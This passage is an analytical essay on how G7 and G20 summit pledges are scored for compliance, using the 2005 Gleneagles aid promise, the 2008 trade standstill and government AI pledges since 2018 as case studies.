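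The four health pledges on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria offer some support for that advice. The two with a short deadline scored +0.75 and +0.89, and the two without one scored +0.25 and +0.33. But one of the high scores came from 2003, when compliance with health pledges was unusually high overall.

Long deadlines do not show the same benefit. The six health pledges with a deadline of more than a year averaged +0.48, almost the same as all 30 together. Rapson and Kirton's model gives a negative effect for dates and a separate one for multi-year timeframes, so it does not support reconciling the studies by concluding that short deadlines help and long ones hurt. Perhaps short deadlines help only in some subjects, or the early results were flukes.

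There is even less evidence on numerical targets. Larionova and colleagues counted 42 G20 pledges with a numerical target, but researchers had scored only two of them, too few to support any conclusion about targets. The large negative effect found for money in G20 pledges conflicts with the finding for G7 gender pledges, where those that named a specific sum had high compliance. The overall benefit of catalysts among the gender pledges was small. Compliance averaged 76 percent for pledges with at least one catalyst and 73 percent for those with none.

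Some other early results look like products of small samples. Naming the World Health Organization appeared to raise compliance with health pledges by 27 points, but only two pledges named it, and they scored +1.00 and +0.11. In one of Kirton's 2006 models, the estimated effect of finance ministers repeating a pledge in the summit year was −2.09, although the scale is only two points wide. Kirton and Cormier wrote in 2015 that the causes of compliance remained uncertain. The larger G20 studies have strengthened the evidence that strong verbs are linked to compliance, but have made it less clear whether deadlines are.

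### Why precision can raise or lower a score

Precise wording can make a government more likely to act. A finance ministry can put a specific sum in its budget, and officials who know the deadline can plan to meet it. Opposition parties and journalists find it easier to complain about a missed target than about insufficient "support". But precision also makes failure easier to see, as it did for donors that promised specific increases in aid at Gleneagles in 2005.

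Suppose the leaders promise in 2020 to raise $100 billion for climate projects by 2025. In equal yearly steps, that is $20 billion in the first year. If a country's share is $2 billion and it pays $1.6 billion, it cannot get the full score of +1. If the leaders had promised only to "support climate action in developing countries", the same $1.6 billion would almost certainly have earned +1.

Suppose the country would have paid only $1 billion without a figure to aim for. The precise pledge produced an extra $600 million but still received the lower score. Setting a figure would therefore appear harmful in a regression on compliance scores.

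The rule of equal yearly steps can also penalise long deadlines. A government that planned to spend most of its money in the fourth and fifth years, after designing the projects, would score badly after one year even if it eventually paid in full. This could explain at least part of the negative effect of multi-year timeframes in the G20 data.

### How to separate the two effects

Researchers could measure how a pledge's wording affects compliance scores by giving two groups of analysts identical files on what a government did, drawn from past compliance reports. One group would score the files against the original pledge, and the other against a version with the number or date removed. Since the conduct is the same, any difference in the average score would come from the wording. Assigning analysts at random would keep differences in their strictness from distorting the result.

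The effect on governments is harder to measure, because leaders will not let researchers choose the wording of a communiqué. But after the summit, a presidency could choose half of the pledges by lot and ask members to publish a one-year milestone for each. Researchers would compare what governments did on the pledges with and without milestones, using measures fixed in advance, such as money spent or laws passed. They would have to remove the milestones from the evidence before analysts saw it, so that a missed milestone could not lower the score. Choosing the pledges by lot would also prevent bias from reluctant governments choosing vaguer wording.

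This would require scoring far more pledges than the Toronto groups do now. If scores vary as much as they did for the Rio summit, an experiment with 20 pledges would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 20 points, which is larger than most effects reported so far. An experiment with all 148 Kananaskis pledges would have had the same chance of detecting an effect of about seven points.

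## The 2005 Gleneagles promise to increase aid

In July 2005, at Gleneagles in Scotland, the G8 leaders made one of the best-known summit pledges to include a sum and a deadline. Their host, Tony Blair, wanted more aid for Africa, and the Make Poverty History campaign pressed them to be generous. Every year the OECD publishes each donor's official development assistance, which covers grants, cheap loans and debt relief for poorer countries. Anyone could therefore check the result without relying on a compliance score.

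### The wording and the national targets

In *Africa* (2005), the G8 leaders wrote that commitments by the G8 and other donors "will lead to an increase" in aid to Africa "of $25 billion a year by 2010", compared with 2004. They also cited an OECD estimate that aid to all developing countries "will now increase by around $50 billion a year by 2010". Both sentences are forecasts, and neither divides the total among the donors.

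Blair's summary as chair was firmer: "We have agreed to double aid for Africa by 2010." The G8 Research Group in Toronto scored that sentence in *Official Development Assistance* (2006), although a chair's summary does not need the other leaders' consent.

The totals were based on targets that the members had submitted separately and that the G8 listed in an annex. This table compares those targets with the results. The shares of gross national income come from the OECD's *Net Official Development Assistance in 2010* (2011). The results on Africa come from the G8 Research Group's 2009 assessment, *Africa*, except the one for the United States, which comes from an OECD statement quoted in KFF's *OECD Nations Gave More Foreign Aid In 2010 Than Ever Before*.

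| Member | Target submitted in 2005 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.7% of national income by 2013; double bilateral spending in Africa by 2007/08 | 0.56% in 2010; Africa target met |
| France | 0.5% in 2007; 0.7% in 2012 | 0.50% in 2010, three years late |
| Germany | 0.51% in 2010; 0.7% in 2015 | 0.38% in 2010 |
| Italy | 0.51% in 2010; 0.7% in 2015 | 0.15% in 2010 |
| European Union | 0.56% collectively in 2010; 0.7% by 2015 | 0.46% in 2010 (15 members) |
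| United States | Double aid to sub-Saharan Africa between 2004 and 2010 | Met in 2009 |
| Canada | Double all aid between 2001 and 2010, and aid to Africa by 2008/09 | Africa target met, by the government's count |
| Japan | $10 billion more in total over five years; double aid to Africa in three years | Africa target met in 2008 |
| Russia | Cancel $11.3 billion of African debt; no aid target | Debts of the poorest countries cancelled |

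Whether Canada kept its promise to double aid to Africa depends on the baseline. The government doubled the 1.05 billion Canadian dollars it had spent there in 2003/04. Paul Martin, who was prime minister at Gleneagles, argued that he had promised to double 1.4 billion, which would have required 2.8 billion instead of 2.1 billion.

Donors had set many of these targets before the summit. The G8 Research Group's interim report noted that the European Union's ministers had agreed on theirs in May 2005. Oxfam (2005) calculated that commitments the G8 had made over the previous year accounted for only $16 billion of the increase, which the OECD then put at $48 billion. Even if donors had delivered the full increase, most of it would not have been evidence of the summit's influence.

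### Which dollars to count

The leaders compared 2010 with 2004 but did not specify in the text whether they meant current or inflation-adjusted dollars. Aid was $78.7 billion in 2004, according to the OECD's *Development Assistance Increasing* (2005), and the OECD's preliminary figure for 2010 was $128.7 billion. In current dollars, aid rose by $50 billion and the donors kept the larger promise almost exactly.

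The OECD instead counted in 2004 dollars, which removes the effects of inflation and exchange-rate changes. AidWatch described this as the baseline that the G8 had adopted at Gleneagles. By that count, aid rose by only about $30 billion. The OECD's method is better, because increases that only reflect higher prices or a weaker dollar do not pay for more teachers or vaccines. But the target's dollar figure then depends on which year's prices are used. The target of $128 billion in 2004 dollars became $145 billion at 2008 prices, the figure that ODI, a British think tank, cited.

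Exchange rates can make a single year's change in aid look larger or smaller than it was. Between 2009 and 2010, Japan's aid rose by 17 percent in current dollars but by 12 percent after the OECD's adjustments. French aid rose by less than 3 percent in current dollars but by 7 percent after adjustment.

Debt relief caused larger swings. Total aid jumped to $107.1 billion in 2005, which made the donors appear more than halfway to the target within a year, but much of the increase came from cancelling the debts of Iraq and Nigeria. As debt cancellations declined, aid fell by 8.4 percent in 2007, according to OECD figures published by lifePR. Excluding debt relief, it rose by 2.4 percent that year.

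### The result in 2010

Donors missed the overall target by $19 billion in 2004 dollars, according to Devex's report on the OECD's April 2011 announcement. Africa received $11 billion of the extra $25 billion it was promised, or 44 percent.

The financial crisis explains little of the shortfall. Several countries had promised a share of national income, so the recession reduced the sums they owed, but the OECD attributed only a little over $1 billion of the shortfall to lower incomes and the other $18 billion to donors that had not met their commitments. When the OECD forecast the shortfall a year earlier, one of its officials told VOA that governments had lacked the political will to budget the money.

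Two G8 members, Italy and Germany, accounted for roughly half of the total shortfall in 2010 dollars. On the OECD's figures, Italy would have needed to give about $7.5 billion more in 2010 to reach 0.51 percent of its national income, and Germany about $4.4 billion more. France had almost reached its target in 2010, but it had promised to do so in 2007.

### The Toronto scores for the same promise

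The leaders repeated the pledge at later summits, so the Toronto analysts scored it again and again:

| Assessment | Summit | Average score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 (interim) | Gleneagles | +0.22 | 61% |
| June 2006 (final) | Gleneagles | +0.22 | 61% |
| 2008 (final) | Heiligendamm | +0.44 | 72% |
| June 2009 (final) | Hokkaido | +0.33 | 67% |
| March 2010 (interim) | L'Aquila | −0.11 | 44% |
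| June 2010 (final) | L'Aquila | +0.33 | 67% |
| February 2011 (interim) | Muskoka | +0.67 | 83% |
| May 2012 (final) | Deauville | +0.56 | 78% |

(The group printed +0.44 for both June 2009 and May 2012, but the members' marks average +0.33 and +0.56.)

Delivery of the money looked much worse at the time. In the summer of 2008, when compliance stood at 72 percent, the G8 had delivered $3 billion of the $25 billion promised for Africa, according to *Hokkaido G8 posts small gains for poorest*, a statement by the anti-poverty advocacy group ONE. ONE's *G8 commitments to Africa* (2009) put delivery at one third of the promised increase by the end of 2008.

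The scores were better at showing which countries were keeping up. Britain received +1 in all eight assessments and Italy in none. The scores were less reliable for Germany, which received +1 in the final reports of 2006, 2008 and 2009 and then missed its target by a wide margin. In the 2009 assessment, the analyst acknowledged ONE's finding that Germany was off track but still gave it +1 because its aid had risen substantially.

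An average of marks also can't show how much money is missing, because each country's mark counts equally. Italy fell some $7.5 billion short, but its mark lowered the average no more than the same mark for a far smaller donor would have. Russia had promised no increase in aid, but its mark counted as much as that of the United States. Russia received −1 in June 2006 for making little progress towards doubling aid, and +1 in 2009, when the analyst wrote that the commitment did not bind it.

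### Dividing a six-year target into yearly marks

To judge a 2010 target in 2006, analysts have to decide how much a government should have done by then. Under the constant-growth rule in the Global Governance Program's manual, a government that promised to double aid in six years must increase it by about 12 percent a year after inflation to earn full marks, a score of +1. A country ahead of schedule may increase aid by less and still earn +1.

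The analysts used a much easier test in 2009. A member earned +1 if its total aid rose by more than 5 percent above inflation in a year. A government could earn +1 six years in a row with increases of just over 5 percent and raise its aid by only about 34 percent (1.05 to the sixth power is 1.34), instead of doubling it. The test also didn't account for earlier shortfalls. A donor that had gone only a third of the way to doubling its aid by the end of 2008 would have needed increases of about 22 percent in each of the remaining two years.

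Even the manual's stricter approach has a loophole. Analysts following it ask whether a country has made progress and can still feasibly reach the goal, and they accept uneven payments, including a year with no increase. This is fair to a government that needs time to design good projects. But in 2006 nearly every donor could still feasibly have met a 2010 target, so analysts could not use feasibility to distinguish a government planning to increase aid late from one that had no intention of paying.

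In June 2006, for example, the analysts gave France +1 for its budget plans, its support for a tax on airline tickets and President Jacques Chirac's renewed promises, though they said fiscal constraints made it uncertain whether aid to Africa would double. Two years later they gave France −1, after French aid fell and Chirac's successor, Nicolas Sarkozy, postponed the 0.7 percent target from 2012 to 2015, according to the G8 Research Group. The later mark was the better guide because it was based on what France had spent.

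*Africa* (2010), the G8 Research Group's interim report on L'Aquila, tightened the rule. Full marks now required a substantial increase in aid to Africa and total aid above 0.5 percent of national income. The average fell to −0.11, the only negative score in the series. However, the new threshold suited only the European members, because the United States, Canada and Japan had never promised a share of national income. The report also applied the threshold inconsistently, giving Japan +1 although its aid in 2009 was 0.18 percent of its income.

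Three months later, the *2009 L'Aquila G8 Summit Final Compliance Report* (Davidson, Logarajah and colleagues, 2010) raised Canada and the United States to +1 as well, although neither gave close to 0.5 percent. The average rose from 44 to 67 percent largely because of how the analysts treated the threshold, so the increase does not indicate a recovery in aid.

Members received their highest score on aid after the leaders had stopped stating a figure. At Muskoka in 2010, the leaders wrote only "We reaffirm our commitments, including on ODA and enhancing aid effectiveness." Members scored 83 percent on that sentence in the G8 Research Group's *Official Development Assistance* (2011), published in February, less than two months before the OECD announced the $19 billion shortfall. The leaders reaffirmed their commitments again in 2011, after the 2010 deadline had passed, and members scored 78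 percent in the G8 Research Group's *Official Development Assistance* (2012). An analyst can reasonably score a reaffirmation as a new and vaguer promise, but as a result the G8 got its best marks on aid just after missing its target.

### The G8 reports on itself

At L'Aquila in 2009, the leaders set up what the G8 Research Group called their first serious process of accountability. A working group of officials published its first full report, the 88-page Muskoka Accountability Report, in June 2010. The report covered 56 development commitments, but Bracht (2010), in *Taking Stock of Accountability at the 2010 G8 Muskoka Summit*, noted that it did not score individual commitments or countries. She considered it a promising step but thought it needed to be clearer and more comprehensive. The G8, and later the G7, then published a comprehensive report about every three years.

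According to Malaria Matters, a health website, the officials did disclose that aid had grown from $80 billion to $120 billion, $10 billion less than promised, and that the gap was $18 billion in 2004 dollars. The shortfall was therefore a fifth of the promised increase in current dollars, but more than a third in 2004 dollars. The report's overall tone was favourable. According to America, a Catholic magazine, the officials claimed "considerable success" while admitting that the G8 had further to go.

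Governments reporting on themselves know better than the volunteers in Toronto what they have spent, including on unpublicized programs. But they also choose what to emphasize, and a report that all of them have to approve is unlikely to single out Italy for falling short. The Toronto group names the countries that lag, but its marks for aid depended on tests that changed from one report to the next. The OECD's figures were more informative than either because they applied the same definition to every donor and showed how much of the promised money was missing.

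The Gleneagles pledge was much easier to check than the $22 billion food security initiative launched at L'Aquila, because the leaders had named a sum, a year and a baseline. ActionAid, a charity, complained in 2010 that the details of the L'Aquila initiative "remain shrouded in mystery", according to Devex. The Gleneagles leaders could still have prevented most of the later disputes by also stating the price base, each country's share and whether debt relief counted.

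The pledge was easy to check, but that did not make it effective. Italy's aid was about 0.15 percent of its national income in both 2004 and 2010, despite years of public criticism. Total aid from all donors still grew by well over a third between those years, after adjusting for inflation. The target may have contributed to that growth, but the donors' earlier plans make it hard to tell how much, and the statistical studies of deadlines and targets do not resolve the question.

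G7 aid has since fallen. In 2025 the United States closed USAID, the agency that had run most of its aid programs, and Germany and France cut their aid budgets in both 2025 and 2026. Britain, the most reliable member in the Gleneagles scores, is cutting its aid to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, little more than half the share it gave in 2010.

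## The 2008 Washington pledge against new trade barriers

The G20 leaders first met on 15 November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Many economists feared that governments would respond to the recession as they had in the 1930s, by shutting out imports to protect jobs at home. The leaders promised not to raise new trade barriers. A government could keep this promise by doing nothing, which makes it harder to score than the Gleneagles promise to spend more.

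### The wording and its renewals

In the *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), G20 leaders said that for 12 months they would "refrain from raising new barriers to investment or to trade in goods and services". They also said they would not impose new export restrictions or break WTO rules to stimulate exports.

The pledge not to raise new barriers was stricter than WTO law. WTO members agree on a ceiling for each tariff, and many of them charge less than the ceiling. A government can therefore raise a tariff from 10 to 20 percent under a ceiling of 35 percent without violating WTO law, even though the increase breaks the pledge.

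*A Summit of Substantial Success* (Kirton and Guebert, 2009) cites The Economist's judgement that Russia, India and France violated the pledge immediately. It also quotes the economist Edwin Truman, who wrote that by January 2009 at least half a dozen countries had violated "the spirit, if not the letter" of the pledge.

The leaders kept renewing the promise, which became known as the standstill. In London in April 2009 they extended it to the end of 2010 and promised to reverse any barriers they had already raised. They later extended it to the end of 2013 at Toronto, 2014 at Los Cabos, 2016 at St Petersburg and 2018 at Hangzhou.

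The language weakened after Donald Trump took office in 2017. At Hamburg that year, the leaders still promised to fight protectionism but also recognised the role of "legitimate trade defence instruments", a phrase that covers many tariffs. In March 2018 the United States announced tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, although the standstill had nine months left. According to Marchyshyn's *G20 Performance on Trade*, WTO reform was the only key trade issue the leaders could agree on at Buenos Aires that December. They let the standstill expire. Kirton counted 29 trade commitments at Hamburg and only one at Rio in 2024.

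### Scoring a promise not to act

Toronto analysts score most pledges −1 when they find no evidence of action, but they score the standstill pledge +1 when they find no evidence of new trade barriers. India earned +1 on this basis in the G20 Research Group's *2010 Seoul G20 Interim Compliance Report* (2011), which covered the period since the summit. But *Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation* (2012), a joint study by the G20 Research Group and IORI HSE, a Moscow research institute, counted 92 protectionist measures by India between November 2008 and October 2012, more than by any other member. That is almost two a month, so the analysts probably missed some. Scoring a promise not to act in this way rewards governments whose actions are hard to find. The same problem affects companies' promises not to deploy dangerous AI models.

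Analysts also have to decide how many breaches amount to non-compliance. The Seoul report gave a score of 0 to members that had imposed no more barriers than the G20 average, and −1 to those above it. *2013 St. Petersburg G20 Summit Final Compliance Report* (Bocknek, Gavrilova and colleagues, 2014) used the median instead. The G8 Research Group's *2009 Interim Compliance Report* (2010) applied a fixed limit to a nearly identically worded pledge from the L'Aquila summit, giving 0 for one breach and −1 for two.

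The choice of rule makes a large difference. This table applies each rule to the number of barriers that Bocknek and colleagues recorded for each member in 2013–14:

| Rule for −1 | Average score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| More barriers than the average member (Seoul) | −0.30 | 35% |
| More barriers than the median member (St Petersburg) | −0.35 | 33% |
| Two or more barriers (L'Aquila) | −0.60 | 20% |
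| Any new barrier | −0.80 | 10% |

Only Australia and Mexico had imposed no new barriers, so on a literal reading two of the 20 members kept the pledge. Scoring members against the average or median is lenient and, more seriously, cannot show whether protectionism is rising. If every member doubled its number of new barriers, the average and median would double too, and no score would change. Such scores can still rank members within one year.

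A member's mark can depend on how analysts count other members' barriers. The tallies for France, Germany, Italy and Britain apparently each include the same 13 European Union measures, because the printed total of 74 is correct only if those measures are counted once. France therefore got −1 without imposing any barriers of its own. Removing the EU measures from these four tallies would lower the median tally from five to two, and Canada, Indonesia and South Africa would then drop from 0 to −1.

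In the L'Aquila assessment, eight of the nine members got −1 and only Japan got +1. Britain got −1 partly because of EU tariffs on Chinese and Vietnamese shoes, even though it had opposed the tariffs. The nine scores average −0.78, or 11 percent, but the group published an average of +0.67.

The scores for the original 2008 pledge also differ. *Comparison of G20 Compliance Scores, 2008–2012* (Bracht 2013) gave the Washington summit 80 percent, based on a single trade commitment. Marchyshyn listed compliance with the 2008 pledge against protectionism as −20 percent. This must be a raw score of −0.20, equal to 40 percent, because the Toronto percentage cannot be negative. The Global Solutions Initiative, a policy research network, published another summary of the group's scores, which put the part of the pledge about export restrictions at 90 percent. That part was probably the easiest to keep,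 because governments facing a recession had little reason to restrict exports.

The standstill may also have distorted findings about which features of a pledge affect compliance. Marchyshyn found that compliance was 34 percent lower for trade pledges with a multi-year timetable and 17 percent lower for those that referred to a past summit. Renewals of the standstill often had both features, and pledges against protectionism scored lowest. The sample had only 20 trade pledges, so a few renewals could account for much of the apparent effect.

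### What counts as a barrier

Monitors outside Toronto mostly counted measures or estimated how much trade they affected. World Bank economists writing on VoxEU, an economics website, made one of the earliest counts. By February 2009, they had found 47 new restrictions in force worldwide, and 17 G20 members had imposed at least one. The economists left out bank rescues, farm subsidies that rise automatically when prices fall, and anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap.

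Later counts were much higher. In 2010, the International Chamber of Commerce reported on a study it had commissioned from the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, in *Alarming levels of trade protectionism among G20 countries threaten global economic recovery*. Global Trade Alert, an independent project launched in 2009, used a broader definition, covering almost any policy that harms foreign commercial interests. Its assessment of the first five years, *What Restraint?*, drew on nearly 3,800 reports of government measures, and a VoxEU column gave the resulting total for the G20. A policy brief that the Global Solutions Initiative published for the 2018 summit gave the highest count.

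| Count | Period | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank economists (worldwide) | To February 2009 | 47 |
| Peterson Institute study for the ICC | To September 2009 | 172 |
| IORI HSE and the G20 Research Group | November 2008 to October 2012 | More than 715 |
| Global Trade Alert | November 2008 to August 2013 | 1,527 |
| Global Solutions Initiative brief | November 2008 to about 2018 | 6,842 |

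The studies cover different periods, but definitions affect the counts even when the periods are similar. The joint Moscow and Toronto study found about 180 measures a year, and Global Trade Alert found about 320. Only 34 percent of the 6,842 measures in the 2018 brief, or about 2,300, were import and export restrictions of the kind that governments used in the 1930s. More than 3,200 involved state aid. A subsidy to a domestic carmaker hurts foreign rivals, but the leaders did not say whether it was a "barrier". Excluding state aid would remove nearly half of the total.

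It is debatable whether health rules should count as trade barriers. The G8 Research Group counted Canada's ban on flavoured tobacco as a breach because foreign producers used flavouring and Canadian ones did not. The Seoul report is inconsistent on anti-dumping duties. Its definition includes them, but its tallies for Argentina, Brazil and China match the measures it describes only if those duties are left out.

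Totals also grow as researchers discover old measures, which makes recent years look better than they were. Global Trade Alert still found more new protectionism in 2013 than in 2009, according to another VoxEU column, even though its staff had nearly six years to find the 2009 measures and less than two to find those from 2013.

The G20 also asked the WTO, the OECD and the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, to monitor the pledge. They have published joint reports since 2009, according to the OECD's *27th report on G20 trade and investment measures*. The WTO estimates the share of imports that new restrictions cover, so a tariff on steel counts for more than one on honey. This share is not a measure of lost trade, because many of the covered goods are still imported at a higher price.

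In June 2010 the three organisations praised the G20 for upholding the pledge. Barkley (2010), in *Trade Experts Give G-20 Poor Grades On Resisting Protectionism*, reported that trade experts disagreed and said discriminatory measures affected over 10 percent of global trade. An article published by the IMF (2012) put the share at about 2 percent for measures such as anti-dumping duties, and found no significant increase in the overall use of tariffs. These figures are compatible because most of the G20's new measures were not tariffs. The organisations were right that the G20 had avoided a tariff war, but the pledge had ruled out all new barriers.

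### Why there was no repeat of the 1930s

After the United States raised tariffs with the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, other countries retaliated. The new barriers did not cause the Depression but hindered the recovery of trade, according to a column on VoxEU. Trade barriers did not rise on that scale after 2008. Possible reasons include the pledge, WTO rules, international supply chains and floating currencies.

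WTO rules cap tariffs, but the World Bank economists noted that most countries had not raised theirs to the caps. The caps cannot explain that restraint, but the pledge may have contributed to it, since it ruled out increases that WTO rules allowed.

Supply chains could explain the same restraint. Parts and components had more than doubled as a share of all trade since 1970, so import tariffs were more likely to raise domestic manufacturers' costs. When Brazilian officials tried to introduce widespread import licensing, an outcry from private companies forced them to withdraw it immediately. The companies were protecting their own supplies and would have done so without a G20 pledge.

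Currency policy also affected trade barriers. In the 1930s, many countries kept their currencies fixed to gold and used tariffs to protect producers from cheaper imports. The economic historians Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin found that countries raised their barriers less if they left gold early. In 2008, most G20 currencies floated, and many fell against the dollar, which made imports more expensive without any new tariff.

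The economists Chad Bown and Meredith Crowley tried to measure how unusual the restraint was. They studied how the United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada and South Korea had used temporary barriers, such as anti-dumping duties, since 1988. Before the crisis, these governments imposed more of them when unemployment rose or their currencies strengthened. Had that pattern held, new barriers in the United States and the EU would have covered about another 15 percent of imports after 2008. The actual increase was far smaller, partly because of exchange rates and partly because governments stopped targeting trading partners whose own economies were weak.

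Kishore Gawande, Bernard Hoekman and Yue Cui studied seven large emerging economies and found that participation in supply chains strongly influenced their trade policies during the crisis. Neither this study nor Bown and Crowley's isolates the effect of the pledge. All G20 members made the pledge at the same time, in the middle of the crisis, so researchers cannot compare them with a member that did not make it. The pledge may have contributed to the restraint that Bown and Crowley could not explain, but that restraint could equally reflect a fear of retaliation.

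One American law suggests treaties had more influence than the pledge. In early 2009 Congress required projects funded by its stimulus bill to use American iron, steel and manufactured goods. After protests from Canada and the EU, it added that the rule must respect US international agreements. This exempted countries that had signed the WTO's procurement agreement or a trade agreement with the United States. It did not exempt China, India or Russia, although the pledge also covered these G20 members. The lawyers who thought the final text added no new restrictions based that view on existing American law, not on the pledge.

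### The tariff rises of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every country. New G20 restrictions had covered $829 billion of trade in the year to October 2024, up from $246 billion in the WTO's 2023 report, according to Agence Europe's *WTO observes increase in trade barriers in G20 countries*. In the following year they covered $2.6 trillion of imports, according to SUFE's *Surge in new tariffs accompanied by measures to increase trade* (2025), a university newsletter's copy of a WTO announcement.

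The increase continued in 2026. The WTO's *Trade-facilitating measures help offset rise in new G20 trade restrictions* (2026) counted 206 new restrictive measures in the first half of the year, compared with 194 in all of 2025. Restrictions introduced since 2009 and still in force covered $4.5 trillion of imports by the end of June, or 29.6 percent of the G20's total. The share had been 22.0 percent in October 2025, according to the trade publication Alchempro, but most of the difference comes from a change in the figure used for total imports, from about $18 trillion in the earlier report to about $15 trillion in the later one. The value of imports covered rose by about 12 percent, from $4.0 trillion.

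Counting measures would have missed most of the increase in restricted trade in 2025. The 194 measures that year were only slightly above the yearly average of 180 that the Moscow and Toronto researchers found for 2008 to 2012, but the import restrictions among them covered around ten times as much trade as was usual over the previous 15 years. Under the Toronto rules, a tariff on nearly all of a country's imports could count as one measure, the same as Argentina's 2013 minimum price for imported inflatable swimming pools.

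The other explanations for the restraint of 2008 also look weaker after 2025. WTO rules, supply chains and floating currencies all still existed, and about 72 percent of world goods trade still took place on the WTO's standard terms in 2026, according to Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10* (2026). None of the three stopped a large economy whose government wanted higher tariffs. They may have restrained undecided governments, or those that, like most in 2008, feared a trade war more than they wanted protection.

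The pledge did not prevent the steel tariffs of 2018. Those are a better test of it than the new tariffs of 2025, when no standstill was in force. Because the G20 works by consensus, the government that most wanted to raise barriers could also block the pledge's renewal. A standstill without penalties can reassure governments that already prefer restraint, but it gives them little protection if one of them later decides to raise barriers.

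Governments also lowered barriers when it suited them. In the first half of 2026, when no G20 standstill was in force, members introduced 282 measures that eased trade, more than in all of 2025. Many were temporary responses to shortages and disruption after the Strait of Hormuz closed.

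## Government pledges on AI since 2018

G7 leaders made their first pledges on AI at Charlevoix in 2018. Donald Trump refused to sign that summit's communiqué, but he supported a separate statement that contained 23 of the 24 AI pledges, according to *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025). Kirton counted 21 of the 24 as dealing with risks. By Kananaskis in 2025, the emphasis had shifted to the rewards of AI, and only eight of the 47 pledges in the leaders' AI statement acknowledged any risk. The separate series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 also shifted from risks toward rewards.

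### The scored G7 pledges

In December 2025, Kirton listed four AI pledges that the G7 Research Group had scored, with average compliance of 92 percent. The list leaves out a pledge from the Apulia summit that Rudolph and MacKellar had scored six months earlier. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen have since published final scores for two more from the Kananaskis summit. Average compliance for all seven pledges is 91 percent.

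| Summit | AI pledges made | What the scored pledge asked for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | Promote programs that retrain workers, including women and underrepresented groups | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | Continue to explore ways of sharing AI research and best practices | 100% |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | Aim to rally partners around a "human centric" approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | One of six pledges on matters such as international discussions, standards and generative AI | 100% |
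| Apulia 2024 | 25 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 48 | Sustain investment in programs that help small firms adopt AI | 88% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | (same 48) | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

Most of these pledges were easy to keep. A government could meet a pledge to "continue to explore" sharing research by sending a few officials to a conference. The Charlevoix pledge, which called for training programs, received the lowest score. None of the seven required a government to restrict what AI developers may build or sell.

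Kirton compared the 92 percent with the G7's long-run average of 78 percent for all subjects and concluded that governments carry out at home what their leaders promise on AI. This comparison overstates the AI pledges' lead, because most of them come from recent summits with high scores on nearly everything. AI pledges scored 94 percent at Cornwall against a summit average of 90, 100 against 96 at Hiroshima, 94 against 92 at Apulia, and 88 against 80 at Kananaskis. Shifting a single member's mark by one or two steps would be enough to produce any of these gaps.

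On the two Kananaskis pledges, one on small firms and one on energy, Japan received partial marks for both, the United States for small firms and the United Kingdom for energy. All the other members received full marks. The leaders also told their ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025. The energy and environment ministers delivered it at the end of October, and Kirton counted 21 new commitments in it.

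### What earned Canada full marks

The evidence behind the Apulia score shows how broadly analysts can read an AI pledge. To earn +1, a member had to take at least four strong actions towards "inclusive and equal AI-based opportunities in the world of work". A member that promoted AI in the workplace but did nothing for inclusiveness was supposed to get −1.

Rudolph and MacKellar's report lists 27 entries for Canada. Four describe the same program, a fund of 200 million Canadian dollars that helps businesses in different regions adopt AI. Another describes a grant of 79.1 million dollars for research by the telecommunications company Ericsson, which was expected to create 190 jobs and 1,200 student placements. Six technology firms in Ottawa shared 7 million dollars for products that included fibre-optic chips and drones that monitor avalanches. Several entries record only that Prime Minister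 Justin Trudeau talked about AI with another leader.

The analyst cited three initiatives as promoting inclusiveness: the regional fund, a second fund that helps smaller companies pay for computing power, and a partnership with the research institute Mila on a data strategy for Canadian culture. These could widen opportunities in a loose sense, but a stricter analyst might have decided that Canada had mainly promoted AI in business and scored it 0 or even −1.

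Two other entries relate to the AI summits. Canada opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, as governments had encouraged one another to do at Seoul, and Trudeau attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A single action can therefore count towards several pledges, and a government can get credit for a promise made at one summit by attending another.

### The G20 pledge to keep talking

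At New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) put compliance at 95 percent by May 2024. It rated 18 of the 20 members fully compliant, and Argentina and Mexico partially compliant.

It would have been difficult for members to fail. They needed one action that promoted cooperation for a partial mark and one that furthered discussion of governance for a full mark. The guidelines set no minimum size for an action, accepted verbal affirmation and did not require a new initiative. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on trustworthy AI by consensus, and the analysts counted Argentina's agreement as strong action on cooperation. Every other G20 country also belongs to the UN, so by the same reasoning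 none of them could have received the failing score of −1.

The two partial marks are also debatable. Argentina had hosted a regional conference that covered guidelines for regulating AI in South America, which sounds like a discussion of international governance. All 16 G20 members represented at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 got full marks, and attending was probably enough to earn them.

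The G20 has done little on AI since 2018. Kirton found that only five of the 195 commitments made at the 2025 Johannesburg summit were about AI, and judged most of those five unambitious.

### The Évian pledges

The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies joined the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

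The leaders agreed on more modest wording. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, and encouraged dialogue between cybersecurity agencies, according to van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met*. An analyst could score compliance with such requests, but a single meeting would largely fulfil them.

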